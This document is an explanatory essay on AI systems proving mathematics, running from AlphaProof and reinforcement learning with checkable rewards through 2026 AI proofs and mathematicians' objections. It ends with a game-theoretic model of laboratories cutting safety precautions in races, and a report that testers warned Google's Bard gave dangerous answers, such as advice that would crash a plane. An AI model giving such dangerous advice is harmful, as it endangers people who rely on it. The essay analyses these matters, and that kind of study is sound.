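A checkable reward is a training signal that a program can verify, such as a won game or a correct proof. Lean provides one for mathematics by checking proofs, and AlphaProof combined it with the search and reinforcement learning that DeepMind had developed for AlphaZero. Several of AlphaProof's designers, including David Silver and Aja Huang, had worked on AlphaGo. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the method.

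1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, because people had written too few in Lean for training.
2. A second network proposed steps towards proving or disproving each statement, and a search explored the promising ones.
3. Lean checked the result.
4. The network trained on the proofs that passed, which made it better at the next, harder problems.

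Mistakes in the translation did little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a statement that the program can prove or disprove, and Lean can check the proof just as reliably. During the contest, the program also generated variations of each problem and trained on those until it found a full solution.

Training in ordinary language is simpler if the problem has a short final answer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up for a small model. In each round the model receives 512 problems and writes 16 solutions to each. A program compares the final answers with the correct ones, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. After 200 rounds the model has made about 1.6 million attempts.

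The algorithm, a relative of the one OpenAI used for Dota 2, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below, and training adjusts the model in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs many problems that the model solves only some of the time, and competition mathematics has decades of them, from primary-school level upwards.

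| Task | Automatic check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a numerical answer | Compare it with the known answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right number |
| Theorem stated in Lean | Lean checks every step | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Proof in ordinary language | Another model can mark it, with some errors | A subtle gap in the argument |
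| Advice to someone leaving a job | None that is reliable | Whether the advice was any good |

The low cost of marking makes the first two rows very attractive. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 130 years of full-time work to mark those 1.6 million attempts. A program can mark them in a small fraction of the training time. So laboratories have a financial reason, as well as the technical ones Hassabis listed, to start with problems that have definite answers.

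OpenAI presented its 2025 result as a step beyond this limit, because an Olympiad proof in ordinary language has no single answer to check it against. Sheryl Hsu, another team member, said the team had developed ways to grade such proofs. Luong and Lockhart mention new reinforcement learning techniques, a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on approaching Olympiad problems. Neither company gave enough detail for outsiders to tell how reliable its grading was. Even a hard proof is easier to judge than most advice, because experts who read it carefully will nearly always agree on whether it is correct.

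### The dispute over the 2025 announcements

OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July 2025, soon after the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind announced the same score on Monday 21 July. Willison's blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, named after Google's announcement, quotes both companies on what the organisers had asked of them.

Demis Hassabis said Google had waited out of respect for the IMO board's "original request" that all AI laboratories hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had waited until after the award ceremony, as a board member had asked, and that nobody had asked it to wait longer.

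Both accounts may be true. Google had entered an official process in which IMO markers graded its solutions, while OpenAI had not. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to enter a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and he said the organisers never offered it an official option for that. The Express Tribune reported that the IMO had asked the companies whose results it certified to publish on 28 July. Google published a week before that date, and Hassabis said it had permission to do so.

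OpenAI's solutions were not officially marked, but this probably made little difference to its score. A few weeks before the contest, Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed how AI entries might be marked, and Myers noted that the official mark schemes were not public. The schemes matter most for deciding how many points an incomplete proof deserves. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that a clean, correct proof is quick to grade, though it also describes OpenAI's proofs as oddly written. OpenAI published its solutions, so anyone could check them.

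The timing of the announcements affected publicity. The laboratory outside the official process got the first headlines, while the one that had accepted the organisers' conditions got attention later, although their scores were equal. Any rule on announcements would have to cover laboratories that never formally enter.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In autumn 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, set up FrontierMath, a benchmark of new problems that went well beyond school mathematics. The Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) reports that Epoch paid mathematicians up to $1,000 for a problem with its solution, and collected them through the messaging app Signal to keep them out of training data taken from the internet. In May 2025, 30 academics met in Berkeley to write harder problems. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and one remembered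 needing a security card to visit the toilet.

The precautions did not cover OpenAI, which had helped pay for the benchmark. In January 2025 Epoch apologised for initially failing to disclose this funding. People then suspected that OpenAI's models had an advantage because the company might have seen some of the problems. By April, one of those models had solved about a fifth of the benchmark's problems, which was better than expected.

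This suspicion is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch did not simply promote its sponsor, since it played down OpenAI's Olympiad score that August. But a benchmark's funding matters more when its problems are secret. Outsiders could not compare the problems with what a model had learned, so they had to rely on Epoch, which had not disclosed that OpenAI funded the benchmark. The Olympiad avoids this difficulty because no laboratory commissions its problems.

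### Staff, computing and purpose

OpenAI's small team of Wei, Hsu and Brown started a few months before the contest, in what Wei called "a mad dash". Wei already belonged to a mathematics team, MathGen, and had been thinking about proofs for some time. Hsu said the company's goal was to build AGI, "not necessarily to write papers or win competitions", and that everything the three did had to be useful for that goal.

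Google DeepMind's effort involved more people than OpenAI's. Luong and Lockhart name 35 leads and key contributors besides themselves and thank about 50 experts for data and evaluations. Such lists don't show how long anyone spent on the project, and neither company said what these people would otherwise have been doing or how much computing it used, although Hsu said the model's thinking time had grown from minutes to hours per problem. It is therefore impossible to say how much work on other topics the Olympiad displaced, though moving three people for a few months can't have displaced much at OpenAI.

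Mathematics had a much larger influence on research before the medals. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Wei ranked four tests by how long each problem takes a top human. A problem takes about 0.1 minutes in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 1 minute in MATH, 10 in the American competition AIME, and about 100 in the Olympiad. Researchers were already working up through these tests, and Wei treated the ranking as a measure of progress towards longer tasks of every kind. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that mathematics became a popular proxy for reasoning because its problems are well-posed and its answers easy to verify, and that new models were setting records on such tests nearly every week.

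The Olympiad target could be pursued with different methods. DeepMind moved its entry from Lean to ordinary language within a year, while continuing to develop its Lean systems. In *gdm claims gold medal*, an exchange on the Grand Challenge's forum, Thaman and Xu (2025) thought Google's result did not meet the challenge because the model was proprietary and used no Lean. Thaman added that the founders' assumption that a winner would need a formal proof system had "turned out to be weak".

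### Better reasoning or only better mathematics?

This work is driven partly by an old hope that learning to solve mathematical problems improves reasoning in general. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites research suggesting that this happens in people and examines whether it also happens in language models. If it does, mathematics is an efficient way to train a general ability, but if it doesn't, laboratories have been improving only the part of reasoning that is easiest to score.

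Huan and colleagues found support for both readings. They tested more than 20 openly available models that did well at mathematics, and most did not carry their gains over to other subjects. They then trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, while the other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers as its only feedback. The scores below are averages over four tests in each group.

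| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Two versions of the model trained on the same problems, one through reinforcement learning and the other by imitating solutions, and both improved greatly at mathematics. The reinforcement learning version also improved at tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, while the imitation version got much worse at them, so the training method mattered a great deal. The paper lists 60.0 for the reinforcement learning version on other reasoning tasks, but its four scores on those tasks average 51.0.

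About two-thirds of the second version's gain on other reasoning tests comes from a single planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. That rise may have come partly from the model learning to give its answers in the expected format. Without that test, the second version's average still rises from 36.6 to 46.2, while the imitating version's rises only from 36.6 to 37.5.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same collection of problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma 3. Reinforcement learning on these problems improved both models' mathematics. But on many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse, so good results from one model are weak evidence about another.

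Their explanation is that this kind of training mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each, and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies and the trained model used the same one every time. When a strategy that works in mathematics also suits another task, the model improves at both, but it gets worse at tasks that need a strategy the training has made rare.

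Although training narrowed the choice of strategies, about 13% of the trained model's answers used one that had not appeared in the original's 16 attempts at that question. The original might have produced it with more tries. Cheng and colleagues also counted how many problems each model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained models usually solved fewer than the originals, especially in mathematics, even when they were more often right on the first attempt. However, on BoxNet, a task the original Qwen rarely got right, the share solved rose from 34% to 51%.

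Other subjects seem to benefit unevenly. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles separately. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics, and science improved somewhat after training on other subjects. Logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the model was trained on them directly. The study suggests that Qwen's mathematics improved so readily because its earlier training had included a lot of mathematics. If so, part of the rapid progress on mathematics tests came from bringing out what models had already learned.

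All these models are small, and none of the experiments used the proof training behind the gold-level scores. OpenAI's researchers expected that training to carry over to other tasks, and Hsu said in 2025 that people at the company were already applying it outside mathematics. The perfect scores of 2026 are weak evidence for this, because they show that fairly general models can now do Olympiad problems, but not that practising them made the models better at anything else. To show that, a laboratory would have to train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, leave the Olympiad work out of one, and compare them on other tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Google reported such a comparison when it announced its medal-level score.

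## Whether the race to solve famous problems harms mathematics

In 2026, AI laboratories moved from Olympiad problems to unsolved ones. Their results now add to mathematics, but they also use up problems that mathematicians were working on. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he and 24 other Fields Medalists had signed. The signatories called the companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

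McCarthy made a similar complaint about chess tournaments, but he thought they were spoiling a subject AI researchers had chosen for themselves. In mathematics, AI companies are competing to solve famous problems, and the competition may harm mathematicians.

### From the Leiden Declaration to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the most famous problems were solved. About 60 people met in Leiden in September 2025, and a smaller group then spent eight months writing a statement. On 2 June 2026 the group published it as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. The declaration warned that AI threatened the reliability of proofs, credit for earlier work, and mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions. It objected to companies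 seeking publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians could assess the results. It also asked mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, and funders to support public laboratories independent of industry. More than 2,600 people have signed it.

The Leiden group was describing AI as it stood in May. Much larger results followed.

| Date | Released by | Question | Standing in early December |
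|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes: can the equations of fluid flow lead from a smooth start to infinite speed? | Proved that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid; checked in Lean |
| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 open problems, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis: do the zeros of the zeta function keep away from the edges of a certain strip? | Quasi-Riemann proved and checked in Lean; other papers at various stages of checking |
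| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Riemann hypothesis: do those zeros all lie on the strip's centre line? | Proved; certified by the Lean community |
| 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI | VP versus VNP: are there quantities that are easy to define but take too many additions and multiplications to calculate? | Proved that there are; both proofs have Lean versions |

The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer explain in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI's October proof showed that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the critical strip on either side. The usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* is therefore wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full Riemann hypothesis lowers this bound to roughly *x*^(1/2). If *x* is 10^16, that reduces the bound a millionfold, from 10^14 to 10^8.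 The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had expected so strong a partial result without a proof of the full hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis superseded it 45 days later.

Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

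The VP versus VNP problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a 20 by 20 grid, each is a sum of more than 2 × 10^18 products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes several thousand steps, and the new theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reported both companies' proofs. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow called the theorem the year's most important result in computational complexity "for now".

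### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the motion they describe always stays smooth. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so a solution that did would reveal a flaw in the equations, which ignore that fluids are made of molecules.

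Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful method to two mathematicians in Madrid, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. They build a flow from infinitely many layers that each behave well alone but break down when combined. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. But adding up the layers produced an outside force that was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

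Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge made the force smooth for the Euler equations, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI's agents did the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, in which friction tends to smooth out the motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Quanta Magazine give these dates.

- 22 August: Buckmaster and Alpöge have a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations.
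- 1 September: OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its newest model to work on all the open ones.
- 5 September: The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours. Checking it in Lean takes another 17.
- 7 September: Buckmaster and Alpöge publish shortly before midnight, with a statement from Buckmaster criticising OpenAI.
- 8 September: OpenAI publishes 12 hours later.

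OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened in private. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck says he was talking about a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee should not co-author. He has apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career by making accusations, a remark Buckmaster describes as a threat.

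They also disagree about how much of the work people did. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". According to OpenAI, its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related Euler problem, the staff moved other agents off the remaining prize problems and told them the result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best ideas between groups. The staff therefore gave the agents a lot of direction, although Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluids to contribute to the mathematics.

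Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before publication, but it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different one. The similarity is weak evidence of copying. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the underlying strategy, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's paper cites the earlier work, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). OpenAI's training records and the agents'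 logs would be much better evidence.

A rumour about a competitor started OpenAI's attempt. Altman wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too". Buckmaster and Alpöge had meant to keep working on a more elegant write-up but published early because word of their work had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop". The race left other mathematicians with a worse explanation of the result, though it didn't make the result any less correct.

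Some specialists are also dissatisfied with the answer. According to Scientific American, OpenAI solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but many experts think of it as having no outside force, and the method may not work without one. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, said he was thrilled and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

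### Solving as a proxy for understanding

The medallists published their declaration three days after OpenAI's announcement. They start from the claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of mathematics, conceptual understanding.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, to those for whom it is the reverse. He places himself among the many whose temperament seems to be wrong by the declaration's standards. Gowers discloses that OpenAI gives him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

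Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians have come to accept numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs, and they routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since people can use much of nature without understanding it.

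Gowers is right that the medallists overstate this premise, but their argument doesn't depend on it. People who care only about solving problems still need to understand the last solution to attempt the next problem, but they lose that reason if a program will solve the next one too. Understanding would then matter only to people who value it for itself, and the problem-solvers would have lost the activity they enjoyed. Nicholas Williams writes of this loss that the end of this era "feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems", in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments on OpenAI's October release.

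### Why the proxy used to work

The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks by which mathematicians measured their progress. A solution reliably brought new ideas, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. In terms of Goodhart's law, the measure stayed close to the goal because a person could hardly prove a famous conjecture without understanding much about it.

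Gans (2026), an economist, replies in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians set this benchmark themselves. They offered $1 million for a solution instead of paying people to work on the problem, and they never excluded computers. Gans adds that nobody wrote an open letter when the reclusive Grigori Perelman solved another of the seven prize problems in 2002. He also thinks that after decades of work on Navier–Stokes, mathematicians should already have had most of the benefits of searching for an answer.

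His first point is a good one. M. Levent Doğan, a Munich researcher whose reply Proofs and Prompts published alongside Nguyen's, adds that universities have long counted papers when hiring. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output "and then blame machines" for producing it efficiently.

The comparison with Perelman is less convincing, because his was a single proof that specialists spent several years working through. Gans's last point does not fit the history of the problem. Martínez-Zoroa introduced his approach in a 2021 doctoral dissertation, so the search was still producing important methods five years before it ended.

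Nguyen offers a better reason to doubt the medallists' account of the past. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Long before AI could prove important theorems, then, people had proved some without anyone understanding the whole proof.

### Mass production

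The medallists feared that the mass production of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground". Less than four weeks later, in October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. It had said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that it produced claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and claimed solutions to special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed, and cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had picked as the most important in mathematics. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

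About 42% of the release came with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed for the whole release that the statements Lean checked matched the original problems. There is little doubt about the match for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, because its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. By the same date OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

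Xiaolei Wu looked through the part on group theory and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". Henry Wilton, who cared about at least 13 of the problems, expected the proofs to take months to check and digest. He described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries to give their work structure and long-term goals. He thought a company trying to ruin the mathematical community could hardly choose a better method than releasing so many papers at once.

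If a specialist needed two months for each of the 722 papers, the release created roughly 120 years of work for one person. The more than 7,200 people who had signed the medallists' declaration by mid-September could in principle share that work at about six days each. But only a few of them could follow any particular paper, and those few might face a dozen at once, as Wilton did.

The papers are more than a list of true and false statements. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove something general. Roman Sauer found that two solutions to very different problems relied on a technique from his own work that replaces one kind of geometric object with another. He was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". The quasi-Riemann paper introduced a new sieve, a tool for studying primes, and at least one later paper has built on it.

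Nguyen expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret such work, and thinks this could be useful because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding. This hope is reasonable when proofs arrive at a pace people can manage. The October release suggests that the medallists were right about the pace but underestimated how much people could learn from the proofs.

### Credit and training

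The medallists also blame companies for announcing solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or properly cited the earlier work. Mathematicians also use problems to train students, and often choose a problem for the skills it will develop rather than for its answer.

The Navier–Stokes case partly supports their argument about credit. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa got prominent recognition within days, but largely because Buckmaster and journalists insisted on it. Few of the 372 October problems will get such attention. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools on unpublished discoveries.

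Nguyen expects AI to upset a system that gives prizes to whoever solves a hard problem first, and he is not troubled by this. He compares it to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by satellite navigation. The comparison works if people want only the answer, as sailors did when they needed to know their position. But a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true may learn very little from being told that it is.

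Gans points out that students can still train on a problem after someone has solved it. He asks why they should need to be first to solve it if the work itself is so valuable, but admits that people have trouble motivating themselves this way.

Gowers tells a relevant story from his childhood, though not in answer to Gans. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same holds for every higher power. He started with cubes and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. Gowers therefore learned a great deal from a solved problem, as Gans would predict, but he did not know it was solved and was hoping to prove a theorem that nobody had proved.

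School pupils and undergraduates already learn mostly from solved problems, so they may lose little. Doctoral students are more exposed, because they have to produce something new. Henry Bradford worries most that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good at research.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes proof to report on its models' progress and to "inform the world about the pace of AI progress". It did not intend to claim the prize. Its stated reasons are close to the definition of a milestone demonstration and include little about what mathematicians would learn from the proof. But OpenAI also says its broader aim is to help scientists, and it has changed how it releases results.

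OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that, for the October release, the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and published rules for revising and citing the papers. It adds that the company will improve the explanations in future papers. On 26 October, OpenAI released three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

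Calling the proofs "raw data" concedes the medallists' main distinction, between producing a proof and understanding it. OpenAI is asking other people to do most of the understanding.

### What has changed in mathematics

The clearest change so far is to a student contest called the "Mathathon". Some students at the California Institute of Technology planned it in August, with 100 teams using AI for 40 hours to work on open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of about $50,000, and got the full amount. OpenAI matched it. Thousands of people then signed an open letter warning that companies would take credit for the students' work and that the contest would produce a flood of poor papers.

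The organisers and their critics met, with help from Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov, and agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate is a 1963 proof of more than 250 pages that fills an entire journal issue. After the 40 hours, some teams would spend two months improving their write-ups with mentors. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship as the discussions began, and Anthropic and the organisers parted by agreement soon afterwards. Their replacements were the trading firm XTX Markets and the Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, a non-profit that Tao leads.

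The event is small, but it shows that mathematicians can change what a contest rewards. The new format gives people a reason to work on solved problems, which Gans thought they would lack. About 2,000 people applied to take part or judge, roughly as many as had signed the letter by one organiser's count, so young mathematicians were not simply turning away from AI.

There is little evidence that researchers have abandoned problems. Gowers runs a group in Cambridge that studies how people prove theorems in order to get computers to do it. He writes that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared now that language models can prove theorems without insights from that research, though he still considers the work valuable. Wu's comments suggest that many group theorists will need new problems, but they don't show what those mathematicians will do next.

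It is also too early to measure students' choices. Most people applying for doctorates this autumn will not start until 2027, and any fall in numbers could have other causes, including the tight university budgets that Alper and colleagues mention.

The companies' support for researchers has grown. On 16 November, OpenAI said in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would offer free access to ChatGPT to up to 200,000 researchers in all fields. By default it will not train its models on their data, which partly answers the worry about unpublished work. But the programme does not include the unreleased model behind the September and October proofs. The European Mathematical Society had called the lack of access to that model "a major problem" for open science. Free access also makes researchers more dependent on a company, whereas the Leiden group had asked for public laboratories.

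### The cost to AI research

The race could harm mathematics without harming AI research. Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes project at several million dollars. If each of OpenAI's failed attempts in October cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, not counting the quasi-Riemann proof, which took an unknown amount of extra computing. These are small sums for a company that got $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. OpenAI gives no figures for staff time, so it is harder to say how much other research its mathematicians and engineers put aside.

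The model was built for more than mathematics, and unsolved problems test it better than the Olympiad, where several models now get full marks. A correct proof is useful even if the model turns out to be good at nothing else.

The larger risk for AI research is that people will conclude too much from the proofs. Alper and colleagues object to using mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning, and the experiments on small models gave only mixed support for the hope that mathematical training improves it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be overwhelming evidence of mathematical ability, but it would not be evidence of good judgement in medicine or law, where no program can check the answer.

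AI researchers also learn less from these feats than they could. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. Wilton complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its failure rates, which is a little unfair because the total of 4,000 problems gives an overall rate. But that rate does not show which kinds of problem the model failed to solve, or why. An account of the more than 3,600 failures would probably be more useful to other AI researchers than another proof.

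## Whether safety work loses or gains from races to demonstrate ability

Safety work is the research, testing and oversight meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. A laboratory in a hurry can easily put it off, because outsiders rarely notice when a test is skipped. Critics of the AI race therefore expect safety work to lose staff, computing power and time whenever laboratories rush to show off a new ability. Others expect an astonishing feat to alarm people, who will then demand more safety work.

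Most documented losses to safety work since 2022 came from the rush to sell products. The mathematical feats of 2026 have caused alarm, but so far people have responded more by signing statements than by hiring safety staff or making rules.

### How a race can make every team less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explained why a team might cut precautions even when it knows the danger. Their model, written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum. It chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. The team with the highest score wins:

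score = capability − safety level

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, while team B has 0.7 and 0.5. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.2, so B wins despite being less capable. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so B's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much the team minds losing. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

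Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Each extra win is worth 0.8 on average, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger, the team lowers its safety level, and its rival has the same reason to do so.

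The two teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. Neither team can now do better by changing its own level, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety.

For any number of teams that know nothing about capabilities, the rule is:

safety level = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

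The level can't exceed 1. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With a maximum capability of 1, they give these chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

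More teams mean more danger throughout this table. But more teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to compensate. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is just 0.2.

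A milestone demonstration shows rivals how capable a team is. Whether this makes the race more dangerous depends on what the teams knew before. In the bottom two rows of the table, going from private to public knowledge lowers the risk. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a later model, gives a general reason: teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, and cut more corners when they discover they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in a highly decisive race, where a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as possible, because the team with the top score always wins.

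In the unpublished note *AI races*, Ord uses another simple model to argue that laboratories are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because they would all prefer alternatives such as an enforced agreement to publish safety research or a random choice of who drops out. Armstrong and colleagues also favour agreements. It is unclear whether competitors can reach and enforce one.

The model applies only indirectly to contests like the Olympiad or Go, where a losing laboratory loses some publicity and a program that plays badly harms nobody. Such contests become relevant when they change what laboratories believe about one another or take people away from work on precautions. The model also leaves out customers, who may prefer a safer product.

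### Google and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. This displaced safety work, although the newspaper did not say how many people moved.

In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews for fairness and ethics. Bloomberg reported in April that employees testing Google's chatbot, Bard, had warned before its launch that it gave dangerous answers. One said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash.

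The pressure on Google came from a product, ChatGPT. Google's researchers had already built similar chatbots, which the company held back partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. Google therefore learned far more from ChatGPT about how many people wanted to use the technology than about what it could do.

### The 20% pledge

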